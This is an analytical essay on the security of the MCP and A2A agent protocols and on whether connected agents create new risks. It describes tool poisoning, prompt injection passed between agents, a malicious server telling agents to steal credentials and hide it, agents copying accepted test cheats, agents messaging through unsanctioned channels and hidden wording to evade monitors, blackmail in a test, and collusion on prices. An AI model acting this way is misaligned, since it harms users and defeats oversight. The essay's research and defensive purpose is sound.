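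The planted cheater did not cause all of the cheating. The 11% amounts to about 20 agents per network, but only six could see the planted cheater's code. In a separate test, Vaid found that seeing six honest agents fail raised cheating from 0% to 14%. The comparison between 44% and 2% was not randomised, because earlier cheating determined which agents had a cheating neighbour. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule, so the spread depended heavily on the task.

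Cheating carried over to new problems mainly within the same conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had not. Among fresh agents that took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated. Warnings from honest agents helped most when they came before a cheat was accepted. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied an accepted one.

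Vaid used neither MCP nor A2A; the agents read the shared file with a local tool. An MCP server could supply the same file, and there is no obvious reason the model would respond differently to the same text. But MCP could widen the effect by giving many companies' agents access to one record.

A2A's opacity could reduce copying, but not if the result is the code itself, as it was in these experiments. A2A's "completed" state means only that the remote agent has finished the task, but a client agent might take it as a sign that someone has checked and approved the work.

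Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, but agents can also start cheating on their own. tbreak, a technology news site, describes a Google DeepMind study of 100 agents working on 71 mathematical conjectures. One agent found a flaw in the program that checked proofs, and fake solutions spread through a shared library to all the remaining problems within 27 minutes. Other agents audited the fakes, warned their peers and filed complaints.

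### Channels outside the protocols

Agents have also found ways to communicate that nobody set up for them. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 472* that researchers found 18,000 posts on a German message board from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents used the board to communicate during a task that involved retrieving information from the web. According to Anderson, OpenAI's agents also left one another messages in file names during the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, and some cited other agents' behavior as a reason to continue.

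Removing MCP and A2A would not have closed these channels, because the agents needed only a public website or a shared folder to communicate. A company that monitored only its A2A traffic would have missed the message board.

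## Who raised which concerns first

Researchers were worried about interacting agents before either protocol existed. On 16 August 2023, 15 months before Anthropic released MCP, *Multi-Agent Security Workshop* (Mehta, 2023) invited papers for the first workshop on the subject at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The launches of MCP and A2A could still have brought the concern to more people or changed what those people worried about.

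### Before the protocols

The Multi-Agent Security Workshop took place in New Orleans on 16 December 2023. NeurIPS's *Multi-Agent Security* lists six organisers, including Mehta and Christian Schroeder de Witt, an Oxford researcher. They said that progress in language models, multi-agent learning and human-AI interaction was creating new security problems, and complained that specialists in computer security, AI safety and policy had few places to discuss them with each other. The workshop was meant to bring these groups together to map the "emerging and amplified security challenges" of a world with many agents.

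Eleven months before MCP was released, Lewis Hammond of the Cooperative AI Foundation gave a keynote about a report he was still preparing. He set out its main argument in his abstract: advanced multi-agent systems would soon be in use, including in high-stakes situations, their risks differ in kind from those of a single agent, and too few people were working on them. He and his colleagues published the full report, which mentions MCP, in February 2025, three months after MCP's release and two months before A2A's.

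Researchers had also begun to run experiments. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, 2025) describes work from February 2025 in which Abdelnabi and colleagues built a travel-planning assistant that talked to outside parties. Without protection, the assistant leaked private data at a rate of 70%, and attacks aimed at deleting calendar entries succeeded 45% of the time. A2A did not exist yet, so they can't have been reacting to it.

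### The first four months of MCP

MCP's own designers gave the earliest warning about it, in the security principles of the first specification. These principles dealt with a user, her host application and the servers she connects to it. They covered sampling, which the specification described as a way for servers to start "agentic behaviors and recursive LLM interactions", but not what might happen when many agents affect one another.

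Willison, who had named prompt injection two years earlier, welcomed MCP on launch day as an "interesting new initiative". His favourite example was a server that let Claude read and change a database on the user's computer. His post had no security warning. Other programmers were more cautious in early online discussions. Some asked how a server would know which person was behind a request, and one warned against encouraging developers to run servers without a plan for authorization.

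In reply to a complaint about constant approval requests, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, acknowledged that prompt injection and malicious servers could do a lot of damage. Claude Desktop therefore let users approve a tool for one chat at most. By May 2025, when Invariant Labs demonstrated its attack through GitHub, many users were choosing "Always Allow".

Security companies began to publish warnings in late March 2025. Sarig (2025), in *MCP Security*, first published a guide to MCP's risks for the company Pillar Security on 24 March. (He has since rewritten it to cover the incidents of 2026.) Five days later came Equixly's *MCP Servers* (2025), based on about a month of testing popular servers. Equixly, which also sells security services, reported these flaws:

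| Flaw | What it allows | Reported share |
|---|---|---|
| Command injection | Running an attacker's commands on the server's machine | 43% |
| Unrestricted web requests | Making the server contact any address, including internal systems | 30% |
| Path traversal | Reading files outside the permitted folders | 22% |
| Other | Various | 5% |

Equixly presents the 43% as a share of the servers it tested, but doesn't say how many it tested. The four figures also add up to 100%, which would be a strange coincidence if they were shares of servers, since one server can have several flaws. They may be shares of the flaws found, in which case they don't show how many servers were vulnerable.

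According to Equixly, 30% of the development teams it notified released fixes, 45% called the risks theoretical or acceptable, and 25% did not answer. The company also pointed out that anyone who can reach an MCP server can send it requests, with or without a language model. It complained about careless code, weak authentication and unsigned messages, problems that had troubled web developers for decades.

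MCP's growing popularity probably explains much of the four-month delay. Attackers have little to gain from a protocol that few people use, and researchers have little to test. OpenAI adopted MCP in March, the same month as these warnings, and Willison wrote in April that the security implications were coming into focus "as more people start hacking around with implementations of MCP". If he was right, adoption prompted the warnings more than the launch did, though some of the delay was the time it takes to test new software.

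### April and May 2025

Invariant Labs published its tool-poisoning experiments on 1 April, and Cross's essay followed within days. Willison joined the debate on 9 April, the day Google launched A2A, so A2A did not prompt the best-known early warnings about MCP. Trail of Bits published its first post about hidden instructions in tool descriptions on 21 April. *Plug, Play, and Prey* (IdanHen, 2025) warned customers of Microsoft's cloud security service about MCP on 7 May.

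Several of the people involved saw MCP's risks as a new case of an old problem. In an online discussion of Cross's essay, Beurer-Kellner, who had co-written the Invariant disclosure, described the problem as "a special form of indirect prompt injection". Johann Rehberger, who had attacked ChatGPT plug-ins in 2023, wrote in *MCP: Untrusted Servers and Confused Clients, Plus a Sneaky Exploit* that he had been calling MCP the "Model Control Protocol" because a server can use prompt injection to control the client. He thought the main new feature of MCP was that an application could discover a server's tools while the application was running.

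Habler and colleagues published the first threat analysis of A2A in the month it launched, whereas the first for MCP came much longer after its launch. The debate about MCP may have made security researchers quicker to examine the next protocol, but Habler and colleagues also had a method they could apply to the design alone.

### What security analysts saw

Most of the security warnings of 2025 were about whether text from a stranger could steer the model or whether a server checked who was making a request. Analysts looked for a specific flaw, showed how to exploit it and proposed a fix. Because they could test their claims, their warnings had firmer support than most of the writing about interacting agents at the time.

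One of their predictions has since come true. In April 2025, Invariant carried out a rug pull as an experiment. In August 2026, according to Sarig, Pillar found criminals using a similar method. They spread a malicious server called "productivity-suite" through proposed changes to public projects on GitHub. It behaved normally for three tool calls, then instructed the agent to look for SSH keys and cloud credentials and to hide this from the user. Sarig gives no number of victims. Pillar sells protection against such attacks.

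The same approach can miss dangers from combinations of servers, but some analysts looked for those too. *MCP Poses Security Risks* describes work by Golan Yosef of Pynt, a company that secures connections between programs. His measure of risk rose from 9% with one server to 92% with ten. If each server added an independent 9% risk, ten would give 1 − 0.91<sup>10</sup>, or about 61%. The rest of the increase could come from combinations, such as one server that brings in a stranger's text and another that can act on it. This resembles the safety researchers' argument that interaction creates risk, although all ten servers can be connected to a single agent.

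Security specialists have mostly treated the two subjects separately. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) is an industry group whose members include Anthropic and Microsoft. Its March 2026 paper on MCP (CoSAI, 2026) covers threats, identity, suppliers and safe operation, but excludes general model safety and alignment "beyond their security implications". The narrow scope makes sense in a practical guide for developers, but a company could follow all of CoSAI's advice without considering whether its agents might collude with another company's.

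### What safety researchers saw

Safety researchers began with groups of agents and asked what could go wrong even if each agent worked properly. They saw the lack of a protocol as a possible part of the problem. Schroeder de Witt wrote in May 2025 that the ways advanced agents would communicate "remain underspecified", and called for standards with security and privacy built in from the start. He mentions A2A once, in that passage, as a recent attempt to give agents a common language. He doesn't list it among his reasons for concern, and he doesn't discuss MCP.

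A 2025 essay from SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, brought this argument to people who work on international security. Vincent Boulanin, Alexander Blanchard and Diego Lopes da Silva first write that agents built on language models are hard to predict, since they can respond differently to the same input. An agent may therefore pursue its goal in ways its user didn't intend. But they argue that even if every agent behaved as intended, the agents could still cause harm together.

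Some of the harms they describe involve an attacker, such as a state or criminal group that tricks agents into revealing secrets or spreading a virus. Others involve no attacker. Agents running a laboratory could fail to coordinate their safety procedures and release a dangerous pathogen. Two states' cyber agents, one for attack and one for defence, could each learn that aggression works best and escalate a conflict that neither government wanted. Groups of agents could also develop abilities or habits that no member has alone, including ways to get around their developers' safeguards.

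Boulanin and colleagues write that AI companies mostly test their own models, one at a time, and that no framework requires or enables them to test how their agents behave with a competitor's. They propose neutral test environments for agents from different companies, coordinated by bodies such as the International Telecommunication Union and the network of national AI safety institutes. They also call for norms of conduct between agents, a kind of "social contract", and suggest that governments ask whether sensitive sectors should use agents at all.

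The case for testing is stronger than the evidence that these disasters are likely. The laboratory and the cyber conflict are hypothetical. One of the essay's real examples is a test in which Claude tried to blackmail company officials, but that behaviour does not require a second agent. Another is the 2010 "flash crash", when US shares lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Boulanin and colleagues fairly say that trading algorithms contributed to it, but Schroeder de Witt notes that later studies concluded the algorithms did not cause it. Microsoft and Anthropic have since produced better evidence by testing groups of agents, but each tested only its own systems, so much of the interaction between different companies' systems remains unexamined.

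To explain why interacting agents are dangerous, Boulanin and colleagues point to how fast agents were improving, citing a finding that the length of software tasks AI systems could complete was doubling about every seven months. Their explanation does not mention MCP or A2A. A2A would have been an obvious example, since it lets agents from different companies interact before anyone has tested them together.

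The safety texts are also less independent of one another than they may look. The Cooperative AI Foundation organised the report by Hammond and colleagues, paid for the SIPRI essay and helped fund Schroeder de Witt's paper. Schroeder de Witt had co-organised the workshop where Hammond spoke, and he adapted several of his examples from Hammond's report. The texts are better read as one group developing an idea than as several groups reaching it separately, though this doesn't make their arguments wrong.

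### What policy writers saw

Journalists and policy groups were more likely to treat MCP itself as a reason for concern. *The risks in the protocol connecting AI to the digital world* (Olvera, 2025), published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* on 24 September 2025, argued that MCP had outgrown its purpose. Olvera wrote that Anthropic had designed it to connect Claude's desktop app to local files and simple tools, but companies were now using it for sensitive data and important decisions before the safeguards were ready.

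Authentication was her clearest example. Samuel Colvin, a volunteer maintainer of MCP's Python code, told her that the project "could have been more deliberate" about it, and that many servers were slow to add it once it was available. Jason Keirstead of Simbian, a security company, worried about tracing decisions. A conventional automated account does the same thing every day, but an agent chooses which systems to use as it goes. If 100,000 employees' machines run agents that connect to company systems through MCP, he said, "your identity traceability is now a total disaster".

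Olvera's concerns also went beyond security. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology gave the example of an assistant that helps someone look for a home. It might combine the person's finances with property data and, in violation of housing law, make assumptions about "good" neighbourhoods. This could happen without an attacker and with every connection properly authenticated. Bogen worried that outsiders would have trouble detecting it because they often can't see which systems interact or in what context.

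Olvera is right that people used MCP widely before it had a settled way to establish identity, but she understates the scope of the original plan. Although MCP at first worked only on the user's own computer, its first specification already allowed for remote servers. She also presents the opposing views fairly. Colvin thought it unreasonable to treat a company that was a few weeks late with authentication as a serious problem, because MCP was moving "unbelievably fast compared to most protocols". Keirstead, despite his warning, expected MCP to help defenders by connecting security tools that previously could not work together.

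Olvera says little in the article about interaction between agents. She notes that MCP lets one AI system ask another to do a task but does not support long chains in which each agent hands work to the next. She does not mention A2A, which was meant for this kind of delegation and had been available for more than five months by then.

Other policy groups had different complaints about MCP. Privacy International's *Risks in turning AI chatbots into AI agents... and using MCP* called the protocol a good way to standardise connections, but argued that the connections make chatbots riskier for privacy and security. New America, a US think tank, worried that a shared standard "concentrates control over how agents connect and operate". Anthropic transferred MCP to a foundation in December 2025, which partly answers that objection, although the maintainers kept day-to-day control.

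The consultancy Forrester issued one of the few general warnings to blame both protocols. According to its *MCP Doesn’t Stand For “Many Critical Problems”*, MCP and A2A can help companies' agents work together but also "create new vulnerabilities and challenges in security". Forrester addressed it to heads of corporate security, who have to decide whether to allow the protocols.

Government bodies published related warnings later. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre addressed the security analysts' concern about prompt injection in December 2025. Reid and colleagues' 2026 report for the Australian government addressed the safety researchers' concern about failures between agents.

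### Whether the launches caused the concern

The dates and the reasons people gave can be put side by side:

| Date | Source | Main concern | Role of MCP or A2A |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Mehta | Security among interacting agents | Neither existed |
| December 2023 | Hammond | Risks that differ in kind from those of one agent | Neither existed |
| February 2025 | Hammond and colleagues | Miscoordination, conflict and collusion | MCP cited as a recent proposal |
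| March 2025 | Equixly | Software flaws and weak authentication | MCP is the reason for concern |
| April 2025 | Invariant Labs | Hidden instructions in tool descriptions | MCP is the reason for concern |
| April 2025 | Habler and colleagues | False identities and other attacks on agents | A2A is the reason for concern |
| May 2025 | Schroeder de Witt | Attacks and failures that arise through interaction | A2A cited once, as a new standard |
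| 2025 | SIPRI | Interaction effects and missing oversight | Neither cited as a cause |
| September 2025 | Olvera | Fast adoption and late safeguards | MCP is the reason for concern |
| March 2026 | CoSAI | Secure use of MCP | MCP is the reason for concern |

Many of the warnings prompted by MCP applied older ideas about prompt injection and access control to a popular new product. MCP also seems to have brought those ideas to a wider audience, since Olvera and Privacy International both wrote about them because of it. The writers most concerned with interaction between agents had begun earlier and gave other reasons for their concern. A2A, the protocol that connects agents, appears less often than MCP even in texts published after A2A's launch, perhaps because there was little evidence that people were using it.

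The protocols may have influenced safety researchers more than the researchers' texts show, since people don't always name their influences. A2A could have made Boulanin and colleagues think a world of interacting agents was closer, even though they did not cite it as a danger. But a simpler explanation for why the protocols and the concern grew at about the same time is that language models were becoming able to carry out longer tasks with tools. That gave companies a reason to connect agents and researchers a reason to worry about the results, and would have done so even if Anthropic and Google had never published a standard.

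## Whether the risks are multi-agent or enlarged single-agent risks

In his December 2023 keynote, before either protocol existed, Hammond argued that multi-agent risks differ in kind from single-agent risks. Analysts who trace most attacks on MCP and A2A to prompt injection have reason to doubt this. Few people deny that connecting agents can enlarge existing dangers. The disagreement is about whether it also creates dangers that nobody could find or fix by working on one agent at a time.

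### The argument that safe parts can form an unsafe whole

Schroeder de Witt argues that security among interacting agents is non-compositional, meaning that parts which are safe alone can form an unsafe system. Since he first posted the paper in May 2025, he has expanded it with more than 20 co-authors, and the newer version also covers attacks on MCP and A2A. The argument has four steps:

1. Agents have private information and goals of their own, and they affect one another through messages or through things they share, such as files and markets.
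2. What one agent does therefore depends on the others, so a group can behave in ways that no member would alone.
3. A test of a single agent leaves the others out, so it cannot reveal this behaviour.
4. Securing each agent separately therefore does not guarantee a secure group.

The paper names four sources of the effect. The first three are that agents know different things, a network can amplify a small disturbance, and a group can have abilities that no member has. The fourth is shared state, such as a common memory, which helps agents coordinate but also gives attackers a way in. As an example of amplification, the paper cites work by Gu and colleagues in which one altered image spread among up to a million agents, in a number of steps that grew only with the logarithm of the group's size. If the number of infected agents doubled at each step, reaching a million would take about 20 steps.

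The paper also makes the stronger claim that someone who read every message might still miss the harmful behaviour. Language models can hide information in small choices of wording, and in experiments by Motwani and colleagues they did so while an equally capable model monitored their messages.

The paper cites an experiment in which Jones and colleagues tried to produce insecure code with two models, a capable one that refused harmful requests and a weaker one whose safeguards they had bypassed. Each model succeeded less than 3% of the time alone, but together they succeeded 43% of the time. At least one of two independent attempts would succeed less than 6% of the time (1 − 0.97<sup>2</sup>), so most of the increase came from dividing the work. But the attacker decided which model did what, and the weaker model would have failed any test of whether it refuses harmful requests. The experiment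 therefore shows that a person can misuse two models together, but it doesn't test whether two safe agents would cause harm by interacting.

### A proof and its limits

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, gives a formal proof that needs only three capabilities. Applied to the traveller, let *a* be the ability to read her passport scan, *b* the ability to send messages to strangers, and *f* a leak of the scan. A single rule connects them: anyone with both *a* and *b* can reach *f*. Spera calls everything that can be reached from a set of capabilities its closure, written cl:

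- cl({*a*}) = {*a*}
- cl({*b*}) = {*b*}
- cl({*a*, *b*}) = {*a*, *b*, *f*}

Neither an agent with only *a* nor an agent with only *b* can cause the leak alone, but the two can if they pool their capabilities. The same holds wherever a forbidden result needs two abilities at once, so checking each part separately is not enough. Spera, who has a provisional patent on a method for such checks, acknowledges that security specialists have studied dangerous combinations for decades.

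The proof assumes that agents pool their abilities as soon as someone combines them. In practice, this happens only if one agent does what the other asks. If the agent that sends email refuses to send passport scans, the pair is no more dangerous than either agent alone.

The proof also applies to a single assistant connected to a file server and an email server, since that assistant has both *a* and *b*. Spera's data have the same limitation. Of 900 recorded runs from public benchmarks, 42.6% included a step that needed several capabilities at once, but one agent with several tools could carry out these runs. Security can therefore be non-compositional even with one agent. In tool shadowing, for example, a description that redirects email does no harm until the user also connects an email tool.

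### The argument for securing each agent

The opposing view combines points from several writers, none of whom argues for all of it:

1. Most known attacks on the two protocols work by putting hostile text into a model's context window.
2. A model may follow such text whether it comes from an email, a tool description or another agent.
3. A chain of agents repeats this weakness at each link.
4. If every agent resisted hostile text and had only the permissions it needed, the attacks would fail.

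Willison's argument that MCP's weaknesses arise whenever a model with tools reads untrusted text supports the first two steps. Wibowo and Polyzos (2025), in *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents*, come close to the last. They argue that building a safe network of agents requires first securing each agent's model, memory, design patterns, tools and guardrails. But they do not claim this would be enough. They accept that an agent acting on a false statement from its own model can pass the error to others, and that preventing such failures takes measures across the whole system.

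Arithmetic supports this view. Suppose a hostile instruction has to pass through three agents, and each obeys it 30% of the time. The whole chain obeys 0.3<sup>3</sup> = 2.7% of the time. If developers halve each agent's rate to 15%, the chain's rate falls eightfold, to about 0.3%.

The calculation assumes, however, that agents are as likely to obey a stranger as another agent in the chain. Suppose instead that each of the three agents obeys a stranger 5% of the time but another agent in the chain 90% of the time. A tester who used only strangers' text would expect all three to obey once in 8,000 attempts. The real rate would be 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 4%, which is more than 300 times higher.

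This kind of misplaced trust is common in how developers organise agents. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), agents usually carry out a coordinating agent's instructions without checking them independently.

### What scale alone would produce

A large group will have more failures than a single agent even if its members never interact. If 50 independent agents each have a 1% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is

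1 − 0.99<sup>50</sup> ≈ 0.39, or about 39%.

If 50 agents each have an independent 1% chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure is 39%. A company that replaced one agent with 50 and saw its risk of a failure rise from 1% to 39% would therefore have no evidence that interaction between the agents affected the risk. Only a risk above or below 39% would need another explanation.

Multi-agent risk may appear in how failures cluster. If 50 agents each fail independently in 1% of runs, five or more will fail together only about once in 7,000 runs. If that happened once in 100 runs, something would have to connect the failures. The cause might not be interaction, because agents built on the same model can fail together when they all meet the same unusual input. If all 50 always fail together, the chance of any failure in a run is only 1%, but each failure affects every agent. Testing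 whether interaction is the cause requires a comparison group with the same models and tasks, in which agents can't see one another's work.

Vaid ran a similar comparison in the study of copied cheating. When agents had no earlier work to look at, 0 of 155 cheated in teams of seven and 2 of 159 in teams of 256, so a larger team made little difference. At the higher rate, two or three of the 191 live agents in one of Vaid's networks would cheat. In the networks where agents could see their neighbours' code and nobody posted warnings, about 57 cheated in the last round, which is more than team size can explain.

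A long chain of agents can also be compared with a single agent repeating the same task. Schroeder de Witt's paper describes an experiment in which GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles. The share of factual questions that the model could answer from the text fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. Losing about 6% of the remaining correct answers with each rewrite would produce this drop. The same model did all the rewriting, so one agent revising its own work eight times could have done as much damage as eight agents in a row.

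Interaction can also reduce failures below the baseline. Schroeder de Witt and his co-authors accept that groups might be more robust than single agents if members catch one another's mistakes. In one of Vaid's experiments, 61 of 80 agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat without a warning. The number fell to 12 of 80 after one warning from an honest agent and to 2 of 80 after two warnings.

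### Replacing an agent with a document

One test of whether a second agent matters is whether the harm would still occur if a document with the same text replaced it. If so, the victim's weakness is an ordinary single-agent one.

Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, came close to running this document test. They tested whether 18 models would follow instructions to install malicious software. When an agent found the instructions in a document it had retrieved, 15 of the models carried them out. When one agent read the document and passed the instructions to a second, all 18 did, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and the two Llama models that had not followed them in the first test. The researchers conclude that models are more likely to follow instructions from other agents than from people or documents.

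The result is only weak evidence for this. The researchers counted a model as vulnerable if it obeyed even once in up to 18 attempts, so a model that obeyed 10% of the time would have had an 85% chance of being counted as vulnerable over 18 attempts. Only three models responded differently to the two routes, and all three would favour the agent route by chance one time in eight. The second agent's job was also to carry out whatever the first one sent, and an agent with that job might have obeyed a document just as readily. The models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

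In several of Vaid's experiments, the cheating teammate was only a file, not a running agent. Vaid planted code that an agent had written in an earlier experiment, and most agents copied it. Among agents working alone, an anonymous snippet of cheating code raised the number that cheated from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60, and attributing the snippet to a teammate whose work had been accepted made no difference. The source mattered slightly in another comparison, where all 84 agents copied a cheat presented as a teammate's and 72 of 84 copied the same cheat presented as their own earlier attempt.

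The document test misses some of what an agent contributes. In the agent session smuggling that Unit 42 described, the hostile agent adapts to its victim's replies, so replaying the transcript of a successful attack might fail against an agent that answered differently. An agent may also have authority that a document lacks, such as the valid login token that the travel assistant sends to the airline.

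The test also assumes the text already exists, but producing it may have required another agent. In Microsoft's "onboarding buddy" attack, an honest agent wrote the words that fooled the victim. A document with the same words might have worked too, but only after that agent had written them.

### Agents that pass their own tests

Another approach is to ask whether the harm could occur even if every agent had passed its own safety tests. Collusion is the clearest example of a harm that could. Suppose two airlines each charge $540 for a flight that costs them $440 per passenger. Each day, 100 passengers buy the cheaper ticket, splitting evenly when the fares match. Each airline makes a profit of 50 × $100 = $5,000 a day.

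If one airline's agent cuts the fare to $530, the airline wins all 100 passengers and earns $9,000. If the rival's fares came from a fixed list, it would earn that every day, so a profit-seeking agent would compete. But if the rival matches the cut the next day, each airline then earns 50 × $90 = $4,500 a day. The first airline has gained $4,000 once and loses $500 every day afterwards, so the gain is gone after eight days. An agent that expects this will leave the fare at $540.

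Either agent would compete if a tester gave it a fixed list of fares. The list cannot reproduce the collusion, because the high fare depends on how the rival would respond. Hardening each agent against prompt injection would not prevent this, because neither agent has to follow hostile text. Neither has to break a rule, since matching a competitor's price is ordinary business.

For other risks, the answer depends on what the safety tests include. An agent that rarely cheats alone passes a test in which it works alone, but fails if the tester first shows it that a teammate cheated and the cheat was accepted. Almost any harm could count as multi-agent if the tests are narrow enough, and almost none would if they imitated everything other agents might do, though such tests would already contain a simulated group. The claim that securing each agent is enough therefore depends on what "secure"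 means. Resisting hostile text is not enough, because agents that do so can still collude. If "secure" means that an agent behaves well whichever agents it works with, the claim is close to true by definition and gives developers little guidance.

### Sorting the risks

| Risk | Could a document with the same text cause it? | Could it occur if every agent passed its own tests? | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
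| Tool poisoning | Yes, because a tool description is already a document | Only if the tests missed that kind of text | Single-agent |
| Tool shadowing | Yes | Yes, if testers connected one server at a time | Single-agent, caused by combining tools |
| Leak from one agent with private data, untrusted text and an outside channel | Yes | Only if the tests missed that kind of text | Single-agent |
| Leak through several agents that have those capabilities between them | No, because a document cannot open files or send email | Yes | Single-agent danger that returns when agents cooperate |
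| Passed-on injection | Yes for the first agent, but later ones may obey because of who is asking | Yes, if testers used only strangers' text | Single-agent weakness enlarged by delegation |
| Copied cheating | Yes, a planted file was enough | Yes, if testers ran each agent alone | Single-agent weakness that spreads between agents |
| Collusion | No, where it depends on a rival's responses | Yes | Multi-agent |

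The best-known attacks on MCP, tool poisoning and shadowing, are single-agent risks. Maloyan and Namiot (2026) attribute part of the problem to three weaknesses in MCP's design: servers can claim permissions without proof, sampling requests carry no proof of their origin, and setups with several servers involve implicit trust. If they are right, preventing some of these attacks depends more on changing the protocol than on changing the model or developing a theory of interacting agents.

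Passed-on injection and copied cheating are harder to classify, because the weakness is in one agent but much of the damage comes from the connections between agents. Li and Xie (2025), in *From Glue-Code to Protocols*, argue that combining A2A with MCP both increases existing risks and creates new ones. One of their examples involves no attacker. A2A describes an agent's skills in loose text, while an MCP tool requires specific inputs, so an agent that receives an A2A task has to translate it into those inputs. If the travel assistant asks for a "flexible" ticket and means refundable, the airline's agent may book one that the traveller can only change, even if both agents had passed their own tests. Li and Xie reason from the protocols' designs, so they show where such errors could occur but not how common they are.

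### How each side can reply

Defenders of the single-agent view can answer that any known effect of interaction can be added to the tests run on a single agent. For example, a tester can forge a colleague's request or plant a record of accepted cheats. Claude Opus 5.5 saw such records in Vaid's study and never copied a cheat, so a team of only such agents would probably not have spread one. But the tester has to know what to imitate, and often learns that by watching agents interact. A good result in one setting may also not carry over to another. Vaid notes that Hu and colleagues found Claude Opus 4.7, an earlier model, copying cheats from teammates' code far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

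Schroeder de Witt's side can cite collusion, and also the fact that no one could secure every agent, even if doing so were enough. The assistant's developer can secure the assistant but not the airline's agent, whose model and tools A2A keeps hidden.

No one can yet completely secure even a single agent, because no defence reliably stops prompt injection. The review *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) cites a test of 30 agents with 1,054 attacks, in which an agent built on GPT-4 failed about a quarter of the time. GPT-4 is an old model, but according to the review, better scores would not necessarily prove that an agent is secure. Most of the evidence for training models to prioritise trusted instructions comes from controlled tests, which do not show that an agent will resist attack when it repeatedly retrieves and rewrites hostile text, as agents in a chain do.

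The single-agent side can fairly reply that evidence for many multi-agent threats is still limited. Schroeder de Witt and his co-authors call their approach anticipatory and say many of the threats they cover are not yet widely observed. The criminal attacks on MCP users, such as the rogue Postmark server, did not need a second agent. A company with a limited security budget has good reason to deal with those attacks first.

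### What each view implies for testing and defence

On the single-agent view, a developer should test each agent against poisoned tool descriptions, documents and messages, and give it as few permissions as possible. One company can run these tests before release, repeat them easily and trace a failure to a particular agent.

Testing groups of agents is harder because there are so many possible groups. Twenty agents form 190 pairs, 1,140 trios and more than a million groups of two or more. Spera's method can help with permissions. If a company knows its agents' capabilities and the rules for combining them, a computer can quickly work out everything a particular group could reach. But a language model's behaviour rarely comes with a complete list of those rules, and Spera treats learning them from records of past runs as an open problem.

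Testers can still choose groups that resemble the ones people will use. They could send an agent the same request in a document, from a stranger and from a familiar agent, without changing its job or permissions. They could also compare a group of agents that see one another's work with a group of the same size that don't. Vaid recommends letting agents see other agents' graded work during safety evaluations, which would have exposed the weakness that didn't show up when agents were tested alone.

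The non-compositional view is a reason to build defences that limit the whole environment as well as each agent. Limits on the environment, which Schroeder de Witt and his co-authors call environment-level guarantees, restrict permissions, resources and shared state so that the worst possible harm stays bounded even if nobody detects the cause. For example, a traveller's employer could cap its agents' total daily spending. The cap would limit the loss from a hostile email, a copied error or a feedback loop between agents. It would do little about collusion between airlines, because each inflated fare would fit within the budget.

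Some defences aimed at interaction make agents much less effective. Schroeder de Witt's paper reports an attempt to stop secret messages between agents developing computer games as a team by paraphrasing everything they said to one another. Without paraphrasing, the team fully succeeded in 15 of 50 attempts to develop a game. With it, the team fully succeeded in 4, or in 3 when the paraphrasing took the context into account, and the agents could still have hidden some information. A developer who tried to prevent secret collusion this way would lose most of the benefit of using a team.

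## Comparisons with earlier insecure networks

People often explain MCP and A2A by comparing them with older technology, and each comparison suggests a prediction. If MCP is like the early web, for example, its developers may be able to add security after millions of people have started using it. The comparisons are most reliable for faulty code, false identities and excessive access, which earlier networks also had, but they are misleading when they suggest that hostile text can be dealt with in a similar way.

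### USB-C and the early web

The Model Context Protocol's documentation compares MCP to "a USB-C port for AI applications", and Anthropic's own documentation uses the same phrase. The comparison is meant to show developers that one standard connector can replace many. It is fair on that point, and it correctly predicts that people will connect more things. But it isn't useful for judging safety, because plugging a monitor into a laptop doesn't normally change what the keyboard does, while connecting one MCP server can change how the model uses another server's tools.

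*Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, the US National Security Agency's (2026) guidance for organizations adopting the protocol, likens MCP to early web protocols because both left developers a lot of freedom and little clarity about safe use. The comparison is fair, since MCP's first specification left out authorization and only recommended approval prompts. The agency also thinks MCP reverses the web's usual pattern, in which clients request data from servers. This is overstated, since only a few MCP features, such as the now-deprecated sampling, reverse that pattern.

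The web became much more secure, so this comparison gives some reason for hope. The web's move to encryption shows how long such improvements can take and what they require.

### How the web moved to encryption

HTTP sends web pages as readable text, so anyone who controls part of the network between a visitor and a website can read or change them. HTTPS encrypts the connection and checks that the server has a valid certificate for its domain. It dates from the mid-1990s, but in 2015 only about 30–45% of page loads in Google's Chrome browser used it, according to *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025). The share reached 95–99% around 2020 and has barely risen since.

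Google increased the pressure on websites in stages. Decipher's *Google Chrome to Enable HTTPS Default Browsing* (2025) gives the dates up to 2022, and the last two stages are plans Google announced in October 2025.

| Date | Change in Chrome |
|---|---|
| 2018 | Chrome labels HTTP sites "Not Secure" |
| 2021 | The address bar tries HTTPS by default |
| 2022 | Users can choose to get a warning before Chrome opens an HTTP site |
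| April 2026 (planned) | Warnings on by default for over 1 billion users who had opted in to extra protection |
| October 2026 (planned) | Warnings on by default for everyone, for public sites only |

The last few percent of page loads without encryption still matter because an attacker needs only one. If one page load in 50 is unencrypted, someone who opens 100 pages a day gives an attacker two opportunities. Thompson and colleagues found that private sites, such as a home router's settings page or a company's internal pages, account for the largest share of the remaining unencrypted page loads. On Linux, HTTPS accounted for 84% of all page loads but nearly 97% of those from public sites. Private sites lag because many networks reuse the same addresses, so an address has no single owner to whom an authority could issue a certificate.

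The web shows that people can add security to a network already in use, but several things made this easier. HTTPS already existed and worked the same way whatever a page contained. Public sites could get certificates for free. Sites could switch one at a time, and a few browser makers could warn people visiting sites that hadn't switched.

MCP has similar advantages for authentication. OAuth already exists, and the makers of a few popular hosts could warn users about servers that lack a login where one is needed. If MCP follows the web, large public services will improve before servers inside companies do.

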